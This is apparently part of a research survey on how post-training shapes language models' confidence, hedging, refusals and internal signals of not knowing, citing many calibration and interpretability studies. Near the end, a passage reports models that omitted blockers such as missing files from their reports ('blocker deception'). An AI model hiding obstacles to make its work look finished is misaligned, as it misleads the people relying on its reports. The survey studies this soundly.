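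In the Mistral line, wrong answers were still longer than right ones after preference training, and the gap widened as answers grew longer. Wrong answers averaged 3.2 tokens and right ones 3.0 in the base model, 12.5 and 9.6 after fine-tuning, and 40.9 and 29.3 after DPO. In the Tülu line, the difference never exceeded 0.3 tokens. These are only averages, though, and many of Zephyr's answers reached the length limit.

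Further fine-tuning may repair some of the damage. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and compared three ways of training it further on the same data. Fine-tuning gave an AUROC of 0.879 and a calibration error of 0.034, against 0.809 and 0.135 for reinforcement learning. DPO did about as badly as reinforcement learning. The training data covered the same seven benchmarks as the test, so the improvement might not extend to other subjects.

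For reasoning models, the best training method depends on when one measures confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. They trained one with reinforcement learning, one by fine-tuning on a stronger model's traces, and one by distillation, in which the stronger model corrects the weaker one's own traces token by token.

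Before reasoning began, the reinforcement-learning model's confidence was worse than chance at predicting which MATH-500 problems it would solve. Its AUROC was 0.255, compared with 0.613 for the original model and 0.734 for the distilled model. Once the reasoning trace was complete, the reinforcement-learning model's confidence was the most useful of the three. Voting among only the most confident tenth of answers to each problem raised its average accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered accuracy by about five points for the other two models. Reinforcement learning can therefore leave a useful ranking of finished answers even if it damages calibration.

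### Can other signals catch near-certain errors?

Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy distinguishes right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 after post-training. The paper's detailed results contain values this close to chance only for near-certain answers, so they do not show that repeated sampling is useless for assistants in general. On 500 right and 500 wrong near-certain answers from each model, agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral 7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B. The 0.78 for base models does not appear in the detailed results. The paper therefore seems to compare base models' answers in general with post-trained models' answers chosen for their high confidence.

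Choosing answers that way removes most of the variation that semantic entropy measures. In the extreme case, reported in *The Alignment Tax* (2026), all ten samples fell into a single group on 40% of questions. Semantic entropy was therefore zero for right and wrong answers alike, and its AUROC on those questions was exactly 0.5. With a looser method of grouping, the share rose to 79%, so some of the apparent agreement depends on how researchers compare answers. Semantic entropy still works on ordinary mixtures of answers after post-training. Its AUROC averaged 0.77 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.73 for Mistral 7B, the assistants in *The Illusion of Progress*.

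Token probabilities also keep much of their ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. After post-training, Qwen3-8B gave 61% of its right answers and 13% of its wrong ones a score above 0.95. Used alone as a yes-or-no signal, that threshold has an AUROC of 0.74. Even among near-certain answers, the entropy of the token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.686 for Mistral and 0.732 for Qwen. However, discarding the fifth of near-certain answers with the highest entropy raised accuracy only from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen.

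A model that gives an answer near-certain probability when it has to answer may still admit ignorance when the prompt allows it. When told to answer "I do not know" unless it was completely confident, Qwen3-8B abstained on 74% of the questions it had previously got wrong with near-certainty. It also lost 35% of its near-certain right answers. Given the same instruction, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B abstained on only 3% and 1% of their near-certain errors.

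### The logit lens

To choose a token, a model converts the hidden state of its last layer into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The gaps between logits determine the probabilities. If the highest logit is 4 above the second highest, the top token is e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as the next. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the hidden state of an earlier layer, which gives the token the model would write if it stopped there.

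Huang and colleagues applied the lens to near-certain answers. In Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, the top token's lead stayed close to zero for about the first 26 layers, then grew past 4 within the next few. They conclude that overconfidence arises in the last layers.

The lens doesn't show that post-training caused this late growth. On average, the post-trained Mistral settled on its final token at layer 28.4 when it was wrong and 27.3 when it was right, compared with 27.9 and 27.2 for the base model. Right and wrong answers therefore followed nearly the same path, both before and after post-training. The researchers selected only answers with very high probabilities, so all of them necessarily ended with a large lead. Post-training changed how often wrong answers ended with such a lead.

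The lens also assumes that earlier layers represent tokens in the same way as the last one, so it may miss information if they don't. In the same paper, trained probes applied to the middle layers could partly separate right near-certain answers from wrong ones, which suggests that the hidden states contain signs of error that the lens misses.

When the models answered TriviaQA questions incorrectly, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 6 in Mistral and 5 in Qwen. On PopQA, which covers more obscure subjects, the medians were 42 and 16. Some near-certain errors may therefore involve facts the model has learned but fails to retrieve, while others look more like missing knowledge. The right answer trailed by about 10 logits on average, so a high rank doesn't mean it was nearly chosen.

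### Limiting how far DPO pushes

Huang and colleagues trace the problem to the DPO loss. For each pair of answers, let m be β times how much training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. The loss is −ln σ(m), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), and it pushes m upwards with strength σ(−m). That strength is 0.5 at the start, 0.018 at m = 4 and 0.0003 at m = 8. It never reaches zero, so training always favours a wider gap, even if the model has no knowledge that would justify one.

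This argument has two weaknesses. The push continues forever only if each pair has a single verdict. If judges split 70 to 30 and both verdicts were in the data, the opposing pushes would cancel at m = ln(70/30), or about 0.85. The proof also covers only the pairs used in training, which may include few trivia questions. Experiments are needed to show whether a wider gap on those pairs makes a model more certain about unrelated facts.

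Their remedy, bounded dynamic margin DPO, replaces m in the loss with the smaller of m and a ceiling M:

M = 3.8 × exp(−H / ln V)

H is the entropy of the starting model's first token, and V is the model's vocabulary size. The ceiling is 3.8 when the starting model puts all its probability on one token and 1.4 when it gives every token equal probability. Once m passes the ceiling, the pair stops affecting training. The table compares the two methods on Mistral 7B over repeated passes through 3,000 preference pairs.

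| Passes | Near-certain errors, standard | Near-certain errors, bounded | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, bounded | Calibration error, standard | Calibration error, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% | 0.282 | 0.279 |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 46.8% | 47.5% | 0.324 | 0.291 |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% | 0.391 | 0.332 |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% | 0.410 | 0.363 |

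The headline reduction of 35% was measured after the eighth pass, when standard DPO had also lost nearly four points of accuracy. After one pass, the reduction was only 2.4%. Developers usually stop after a few passes, so the 35% figure mostly measures protection against overtraining.

The starting model was also Mistral's finished assistant, which already made 1,615 near-certain errors. The bounded method's lowest count was 1,480, which is 8% lower but still at least 15 times the base model's. The method therefore limits further damage to calibration but doesn't restore what earlier training removed. A result for the Tülu line is more encouraging because it starts from the version before preference training. After two passes, standard DPO produced 132 near-certain errors and the bounded method produced 94. On Qwen3-8B, the bounded method made no useful difference.

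Making the ceiling depend on the model's uncertainty seems to add little over a fixed one. In a pilot with 2,000 questions, standard DPO produced 153 near-certain errors and a fixed ceiling produced 142. Nine versions of the uncertainty-based ceiling each produced between 138 and 143.

### Stated confidence

Post-training also changes the number a model gives when asked how sure it is, sometimes for the better. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Each model's answer was the option it assigned the highest probability, and a second prompt asked for the probability that this answer was right. The results for Llama 3.1 8B follow, with calibration errors in percentage points.

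| Base → post-trained | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, option probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 82.2% → 82.2% | 49.2% → 90.4% | 33.0 → 8.5 | 8.0 → 8.5 |
| MMLU | 64.1% → 68.4% | 48.2% → 91.8% | 16.6 → 23.7 | 0.5 → 5.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.8% → 75.9% | 46.8% → 91.1% | 24.0 → 15.9 | 7.7 → 11.5 |

On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, stated confidence rose from 49% in the base model to 90% after post-training, while accuracy stayed at 82%. Calibration improved because the base model had been underconfident by a wider margin than the post-trained model was overconfident. On MMLU, where the model was right less often, almost the same increase in confidence made calibration worse.

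Llama's average stated confidence hardly varied with difficulty. On all three benchmarks, it was just under 50% for the base model and just over 90% for the post-trained one. Post-training seems to have replaced one nearly constant level with another, and calibration improved wherever the new level was closer to the model's accuracy. Across all three models, the calibration error of stated confidence fell in six of nine comparisons, while that of the option probabilities rose in all nine.

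Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with answer probabilities in 30 models and found that stated confidence was less well calibrated in post-trained models, with an average calibration error of 0.287, than in base models, with 0.191. The prompts may explain part of the difference. The base models' prompts included two solved examples with confidence scores of 4 to 6 out of 10, which the models may have copied. The post-trained models' prompts had no solved examples, and the only score in them, if any, was a 2 that illustrated the format.

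On individual questions, stated confidence correlated only weakly with the model's own probabilities, with an average correlation of 0.135. The average was 0.118 for base models and 0.172 for post-trained ones, a difference that could be chance. Larger post-trained models often gave their chosen answer a probability close to 1, which left little variation for stated confidence to match. The correlation measures whether the two kinds of confidence agree, not whether either is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

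Remarks that contained no information about the answer also affected stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues put criticism, praise or nonsense (such as "Square circles can run faster than triangles") before the question. All three raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with the models' probabilities.

For two sets of questions with free-form answers, the researchers instead used semantic entropy to measure the model's internal uncertainty. Stated confidence usually tracked this uncertainty more closely after post-training. A post-trained model can therefore be overconfident overall and still state somewhat lower confidence in answers it would change if asked again.

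## Training models to hedge when they are unsure

Preference training tends to remove hedges everywhere or add them everywhere, because judges rarely know which answers the model is unsure of. A developer who first measures the model's uncertainty can train it to hedge only when it is unsure, either by giving it example answers with suitable hedges or by rewarding it for stating its confidence accurately.

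### Faithful uncertainty tuning

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* fine-tunes an assistant on its own answers, with hedges added. The method, faithful uncertainty tuning, requires a set of questions but no answer key. For each question, the researchers:

1. sample ten answers from the model;
2. split each answer into separate claims (they skipped this step in practice, since at least 98% of the answers made only one claim);
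3. calculate the model's confidence in each claim, which is the share of the other nine answers that don't contradict it;
4. look up a hedge for that level of confidence;
5. rewrite the claim with the hedge.

The model then learns to imitate the rewritten answers. The hedges come from a review of how people interpret them. The mapping below is for comparisons with nine other answers.

| Other answers that agree | Confidence | Hedge |
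|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | impossible |
| 1 | 0.11 | almost impossible |
| 2 | 0.22 | unlikely |
| 3 | 0.33 | somewhat doubtful |
| 4 | 0.44 | possible |
| 5 or 6 | 0.56 or 0.67 | likely |
| 7 | 0.78 | quite likely |
| 8 | 0.89 | very likely |
| 9 | 1 | certain |

Suppose eight of the ten answers name Woody Allen as the director of the film *Anything Else*, and the other two each name someone different. Each Woody Allen answer matches seven of the other nine, so each becomes "It is quite likely that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else*." The other two answers match none of the rest, so they each get a confidence of 0 and the hedge "It is impossible that". All ten sentences go into the training data. The model should still name Woody Allen about 80% of the time, but with a hedge that matches how often it gives that answer.

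The low end of the scale produces strange replies. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, one trained model wrote, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." That model used "impossible" or "almost impossible" in more than half of its answers on PopQA, which the researchers used for both training and testing. "I don't know" would often be a more natural reply.

The researchers tried both putting the hedge within the sentence and adding it afterward as a separate sentence, such as "It is very likely." The table shows faithfulness scores (0.5 is chance) on PopQA questions kept out of the training data.

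| | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Original model, asked to hedge | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Trained, hedge appended | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Trained, hedge woven in | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Training the models on answers with hedges woven in improved faithfulness far more than asking them to hedge did, and it raised these small models' scores above 0.7, which leading models rarely exceed. However, GPT-5 judged how decisive each answer sounded using the same table of phrases that was used to create the hedges. The scores therefore measure how well the models learned the table, and human readers might interpret some of the sentences differently.

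Accuracy fell slightly. With woven hedges, OLMo 2 13B went from 23.6% to 21.9% on PopQA, from 44.7% to 41.4% on Natural Questions and from 66.1% to 65.7% on TriviaQA. An answer counted as right if it contained the correct name, so "It is impossible that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else*" would count. The figures are therefore better read as a check that the model still gives the same names, which was the aim. The researchers also compared 20 answers per question from before and after training and found little change in how often the model gave each answer.

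The method can't correct errors that a model makes consistently. If all ten answers give the same wrong name, the training example will include the phrase "It is certain". This is a serious weakness for assistants, because Huang and colleagues found that near-certain errors become much more common after post-training.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can teach a model when its confidence is misplaced by comparing its answers with correct ones, but ordinary reward models encourage overconfidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added random confidence scores to existing answers. Reward models rated the same answer higher when its confidence score was high than when it was low, whether the answer was good or bad.

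Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One fine-tunes the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that judges had chosen and low confidence on those they had rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores:

adjusted reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer without its stated confidence, r̄ is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If r̄ is 1, an answer with r = 2 gets a final reward of 2.8 when its stated confidence is 0.9, but only 1.2 when it is 0.1. An answer with r = 0 gets −0.8 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.8 at 0.1.

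This discourages confidence in poor answers, but it doesn't reward intermediate confidence. The adjustment is linear in s, so the highest expected reward always comes from a confidence of 1 or 0, even for an answer likely to score only slightly above average.

The remedies improved calibration more reliably than the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. On SciQ, Llama 3 8B had a calibration error of 0.068 after ordinary RLHF, compared with 0.027 with the modified reward model and 0.032 with the adjusted scores. But AUROC, which measures the ranking, fell from 0.651 after ordinary RLHF to 0.612 and 0.589 with the two remedies, respectively. The model got about 90% of these questions right, so it could have had a low calibration error by stating about 90% confidence every time.

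Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used a reward that does favour intermediate confidence. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty in weather forecasting. Suppose a model has found an answer with a 30% chance of being right.

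| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |

The model gets the highest average reward when it states its confidence honestly. If it were rewarded only for correctness, its average reward would be 0.3 whatever confidence it stated, so training would teach it nothing about confidence.

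In general, an answer with probability p of being right and stated confidence q receives an average reward of p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model maximizes its reward for any given answer by stating its true probability of being right. Its average reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The correctness term is essential because, with only the Brier penalty, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving wrong answers with a confidence of zero.

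Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another penalty that favours honest forecasts, would bring that problem back. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would score an average of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0. The wrong answer would score higher on average than any honest one with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

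Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other benchmarks.

| | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, other benchmarks | Calibration error | AUROC |
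|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Rewarded for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Rewarded for both | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The extra reward barely reduced accuracy. Prompting the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the training improved calibration much more than the prompt did. The near-perfect calibration on similar questions may depend partly on the model noticing that a paragraph is missing, a cue that ordinary trivia questions don't provide. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same reward but also draws on confidence the model expresses while reasoning.

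A single number can't show which claims in a longer text are doubtful. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, therefore rewarded a model for how well its text helped a reader make predictions. They first sampled many paragraphs on a topic from Llama 2 7B. Another model summarised these into one paragraph, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared, and they then trained Llama to imitate these summaries.

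Reinforcement learning came next. A simulated reader received only Llama's paragraph and a related question, then assigned probabilities to the possible answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave the correct answer. If the reader put 60% on the correct answer, the reward was ln 0.6, or −0.51. If it put 95% on a wrong answer and 5% on the correct one, the reward was −3.0. Taking the logarithm doesn't encourage deliberate errors here, because the reward depends on the probability given to the correct answer rather than on Llama's confidence in its own answer.

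Human readers made better-calibrated predictions from the trained model's paragraphs than from those of a model trained only for factual accuracy, and their predictions were about as accurate. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science and biomedical questions. It also carried over to biographies, which were not part of the training.

### Do benchmarks teach models to guess?

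A model trained to hedge when it is unsure could score worse on benchmarks that count only right answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that on such tests "I don't know" is never the best reply, whatever the test-taker believes. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning credit, while "I don't know" has none. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but might still score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contained a hallucination.

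They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then scores an average of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is above t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2). Answering at 80% confidence then gains 0.2 points on average, while answering at 60% loses 0.6.

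This score is closely related to the reward used by Damani and colleagues. Multiplying it by 1 − t means that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. If the model answers whenever its stated confidence is above the threshold t, the average of this rescaled score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is exactly half of their reward. Training with their reward is therefore like training with the rescaled score at every threshold at once.

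One objection is that the proof describes an ideal test-taker, whereas benchmark scores affect a model only if developers use them to choose or reward models. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers does this directly. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, it raised calibration error on the other benchmarks from 0.40 to 0.46. This supports the argument, but the increase is modest and the model was already badly calibrated.

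The argument also explains the lack of refusals better than the lack of hedges. A model that writes "15 June, but I'm not sure" can still get full credit if the date is right and the grader checks only the date. Judges who mark down hedged answers are a more likely cause of the lack of hedges.

Thresholds are useful only if the model's confidence is informative, since a model that is nearly certain of a wrong answer will give it at almost any threshold. A model might also learn to admit ignorance only when the instructions mention a penalty, which users rarely do. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty depends on the application, and that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores hedges, omitted details and clarifying questions.

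### Current models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a short section on hallucinations, which covers cases users flagged, but no separate section on how often the model declines to answer. It also includes tests of related behaviour, such as what the model tells users when its search tool is broken.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that, in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Additional instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls such omissions "blocker deception".

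A model that doesn't mention a missing file may not be uncertain, since it could have received an error message about the file. But the effect on readers is similar, because they see finished work with no sign that anything is wrong. The success of the added instructions suggests that the models could often recognise the obstacles but didn't report them. Permission to say "I don't know" had a similar effect in the trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues.

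### Reporting uncertainty or imitating it

A model trained to hedge may assess each answer before choosing a hedge, or it may only learn to hedge on certain kinds of questions, such as those about little-known films. Either would improve faithfulness, because a model's answers vary more on obscure questions.

Faithful uncertainty tuning generalized well to other trivia datasets. OLMo 2 13B, trained only on PopQA, scored 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA. Since it gets far more TriviaQA questions right, it can't just be hedging at a fixed rate. But in all three datasets, more obscure questions tend to be harder, so these results don't rule out imitation.

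Repeated answers to a single question are better evidence, because differences between them can't be due to the question's difficulty. When asked who directed *Anything Else*, the trained model usually wrote that it was "very likely" Woody Allen, but once wrote that it was "almost impossible" that the director was Hartman Genus.

However, both hedges came before the name. After writing "It is almost impossible that", the model may have picked an unlikely name to fit. Forcing it to begin with "It is very likely that" would show whether the hedge influences the answer. Appended hedges, which come after the answer, avoid this problem and still scored 0.73 to 0.74 on the three sets. This suggests the model learns to assess its own answers to some extent.

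Two other tests could separate reporting from imitation more clearly:

- **Compare the hedges with another model's answers.** If OLMo 2 13B's hedges match the consistency of a different model's answers as well as they match its own, they probably reflect how hard the question is.
- **Teach the model new facts without any hedged examples.** If its hedges report uncertainty, they should disappear for those facts and stay for similar ones it hasn't learned.

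Editing the hidden states associated with hedging would provide a further check.

The results from Damani and colleagues also point to some real self-assessment. Lowering confidence uniformly could have improved calibration on the other benchmarks, but it couldn't have raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.68. The model's confidence was still inconsistent, though. When it gave several incompatible answers to the same question on unfamiliar benchmarks, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

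A precise figure can also make a weak claim look well founded. In a biography of the Formula One designer Rory Byrne, the model trained by Band and colleagues was unsure whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland, although he is South African. It also gave 90% confidence to the claim that he had won several design awards, including the Loeb Award, a prize for financial journalism.

A separate process can add useful hedges to a model's answer. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate how confident an answer sounds and adjust that estimate using questions with known answers. They then look up suitable hedges and have a language model rewrite the answer with them. This improved calibration by up to 58% on questions like those used for the adjustment, and the original model needed no training. The hedges can help a reader decide what to check,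 even if the original model cannot assess its own uncertainty.

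## Separate internal signals for sounding unsure and for not knowing

A model could have one internal signal that makes it sound unsure and another that indicates whether it has learned a fact. Training could then change the first without changing the second. Researchers have looked for both signals in hidden states, mostly in models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and have altered them to see how the answers change.

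### A direction for doubtful wording

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, studied three small assistants, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They asked each one trivia questions and told it to hedge if unsure. A larger Llama model then scored how doubtful each answer sounded, from 0 for a flat statement to 1 for a refusal.

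They picked the questions with the most doubtful and the most confident answers. At each layer, they recorded the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. The direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

r = (average for doubtful answers − average for confident answers) / length of the difference

If a hidden state had only two numbers and the averages were (4, 3) and (1, −1), the difference would be (3, 4). Dividing that by its length, 5, would give r = (0.6, 0.8). Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. Fein and colleagues used a similar subtraction to reduce the bias against hedges in reward models.

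From the middle layers onwards, the two groups of questions formed separate clusters, and the directions from three different datasets were very similar. But the scoring treats a refusal as the most doubtful answer, so the direction may represent refusing at least as much as hedging. The two groups also contain different questions, so part of the difference between the clusters could be how obscure the questions are.

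### How doubtful wording differs from semantic entropy

Ji and colleagues compared the doubt in a model's wording with its semantic entropy over ten answers. The correlation, averaged over three datasets, was about 0.3 for each of the small models and 0.60 for Llama 3.1 70B. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.59 on TriviaQA but only 0.05 on PopQA.

The PopQA figure probably exaggerates the mismatch. When the researchers asked Llama which TV creatures ate Blue String Pudding (the Clangers), it replied in all ten samples, in one form or another, that it didn't know. These replies counted as having the same meaning, so semantic entropy was zero even though each one expressed as much doubt as possible. Llama refused this consistently on 31% of PopQA questions and 1.4% of TriviaQA questions.

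A similar separation appears for stated confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes on the base version of Qwen2.5 7B to predict its stated confidence and its actual accuracy. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction). But the relationship seems to depend on the prompt. Directions based on contrasting groups of answers had a cosine of 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence together. Even signals at right angles may not be independent, because hidden states can vary along both directions at once.

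### Does the mismatch predict errors?

If wording and semantic entropy carry different information, a confident answer with high semantic entropy should be especially suspect. Ji and colleagues tested this by training a simple classifier to predict hallucinations from each signal alone and from both together. The table shows their results averaged over the three small models, along with the share of questions those models refused.

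| Dataset | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, doubtful wording | AUROC, both | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.743 | 0.710 | 0.758 | 4% |
| NQ-Open | 0.622 | 0.604 | 0.658 | 8% |
| PopQA | 0.635 | 0.697 | 0.750 | 32% |

Adding the wording to semantic entropy improved hallucination detection in all nine combinations of model and dataset. But refusals counted as non-hallucinations, so doubtful wording could help only by identifying questions the model would refuse. The improvement was largest on PopQA, where refusals were most common, which fits this explanation. Testing only the attempted answers would show whether the mismatch itself is informative.

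The researchers also trained probes to estimate both signals from the question's hidden state, which avoids sampling ten answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, using these estimates lowered the AUROC from 0.797 to 0.735 on TriviaQA and from 0.660 to 0.572 on NQ-Open, but hardly at all on PopQA. A program could therefore flag some risky questions before the model begins its reply.

### Adding the direction to hidden states

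Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to a model's hidden states as it writes, to change its behaviour. Ji and colleagues replaced each hidden state h with h + αr, where r is the direction. A positive α made answers more doubtful, and a negative α made them more assertive.

They then applied this only to answers their detector had flagged, and used a larger α the more the model's semantic entropy exceeded the doubt in its wording. The table shows averages over the three datasets. A confident error here is a wrong answer whose wording scored below a threshold for doubt. Before steering, nearly all errors were confident.

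| Model | Confident errors | All errors | Right answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 32.4% → 25.7% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 46.9% → 35.4% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 48.1% → 43.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 29.7% → 27.0% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

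Steering the models by adding the direction made right answers slightly rarer, so it didn't make them more knowledgeable. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral, about two thirds of the fall in confident errors came from the models giving fewer wrong answers and refusing more. In the other two models, most of the fall came from wrong answers that now sounded doubtful.

In a control experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, adding random vectors of the same size as the direction also reduced confident errors, but by less. On TriviaQA, the rate fell from 23.3% to 20.1% with random vectors and to 19.0% with the real direction. On NQ-Open, it fell from 40.2% to 35.2% and 26.2%, respectively. Random vectors hardly changed how doubtful wrong answers sounded, while the real direction raised their average score on NQ-Open from 0.37 to 0.54. So the direction does affect wording, but the headline reduction of about 30% in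 confident errors overstates its specific effect.

### Recognising an unfamiliar name

Doubtful wording is useful only if the model has some internal signal that a fact is missing. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for such a signal with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. These directions are called features, and many are active only on text about one recognisable thing.

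The researchers asked two Gemma 2 base models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. To find features for unknown names, they took the share of unknown names on which each feature was active and subtracted the share of known names on which it was active. They did the reverse to find features for known names. They kept the features that best separated known from unknown names across all four types.

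The best "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on Wilson Brown, a made-up player, and on altered titles such as "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers.

These features came from the base model, yet they affected refusals in the chat model. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Refusals fell sharply when they edited the model's weights so that it could no longer write along that feature's direction. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added vectors were also about twice as long as the hidden states, so the experiments show what the features can do more than what they normally do.

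The "unknown" feature also seems to interfere with recall. Attention heads copy information from earlier words to later ones, and some heads in Gemma retrieve facts about a name. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to known names.

The same features strongly affected refusal but had much less influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew a player or film, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed this only slightly.

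A different feature, in the chat model Gemma 2B, was active on phrases about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation". Its activation before the model answered predicted whether the answer would be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.732 even when refusals were excluded. The model can therefore have an internal signal of a likely error on questions it goes on to answer.

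### How familiarity suppresses a default refusal

Refusal appears to be the default in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features becomes active whenever the text is formatted as a conversation with a user, and unfamiliar names make these features more active. Familiar names activate other features that suppress the "can't answer" features.

Haiku replied that it could find no record of Michael Batkin when asked which sport he plays. It answered "Basketball" for Michael Jordan because features linked to Jordan suppressed the refusal. Strengthening these "known answer" features in the Batkin question made Haiku name a sport, apparently at random. Without the chat format, Haiku completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball", which suggests that post-training added the default refusal.

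This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact, as with obscure questions about famous people. Haiku wrongly credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a well-known paper on image recognition. The "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because the name was familiar. Suppressing them strengthened the "can't answer" features and eventually produced a refusal.

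The evidence comes from a few prompts, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. Strengthening the features for unfamiliar names also did not make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. The circuit is probably only part of what determines whether the model answers.

### Refusing is not the same as not knowing

A model could refuse because of cues other than a missing fact. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested this with 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the models' training data ended. Probes read the hidden state just before the first token of the reply. Each probe had to outperform classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words, topic and any year it mentioned.

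For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was 7.4 percentage points better than the best such classifier at predicting whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly. At predicting whether an answer would be right, it was only 2.4 points better over all the questions and at most 3 points better on any subset. Kazei's explanation is that a model must compute its choice to refuse but doesn't have to represent whether its answer is true.

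The contrast doesn't hold for every model. Gemma 2 2B had an even larger gain for refusal, at 16.3 points, but Llama 3.2 3B gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance. On PopQA and TriviaQA, Llama's hidden states did predict correctness, beating question features by 24.9 and 21.3 points. About 83% of that advantage remained when Kazei left out refusals, so the advantage didn't come only from detecting that the model was about to refuse.

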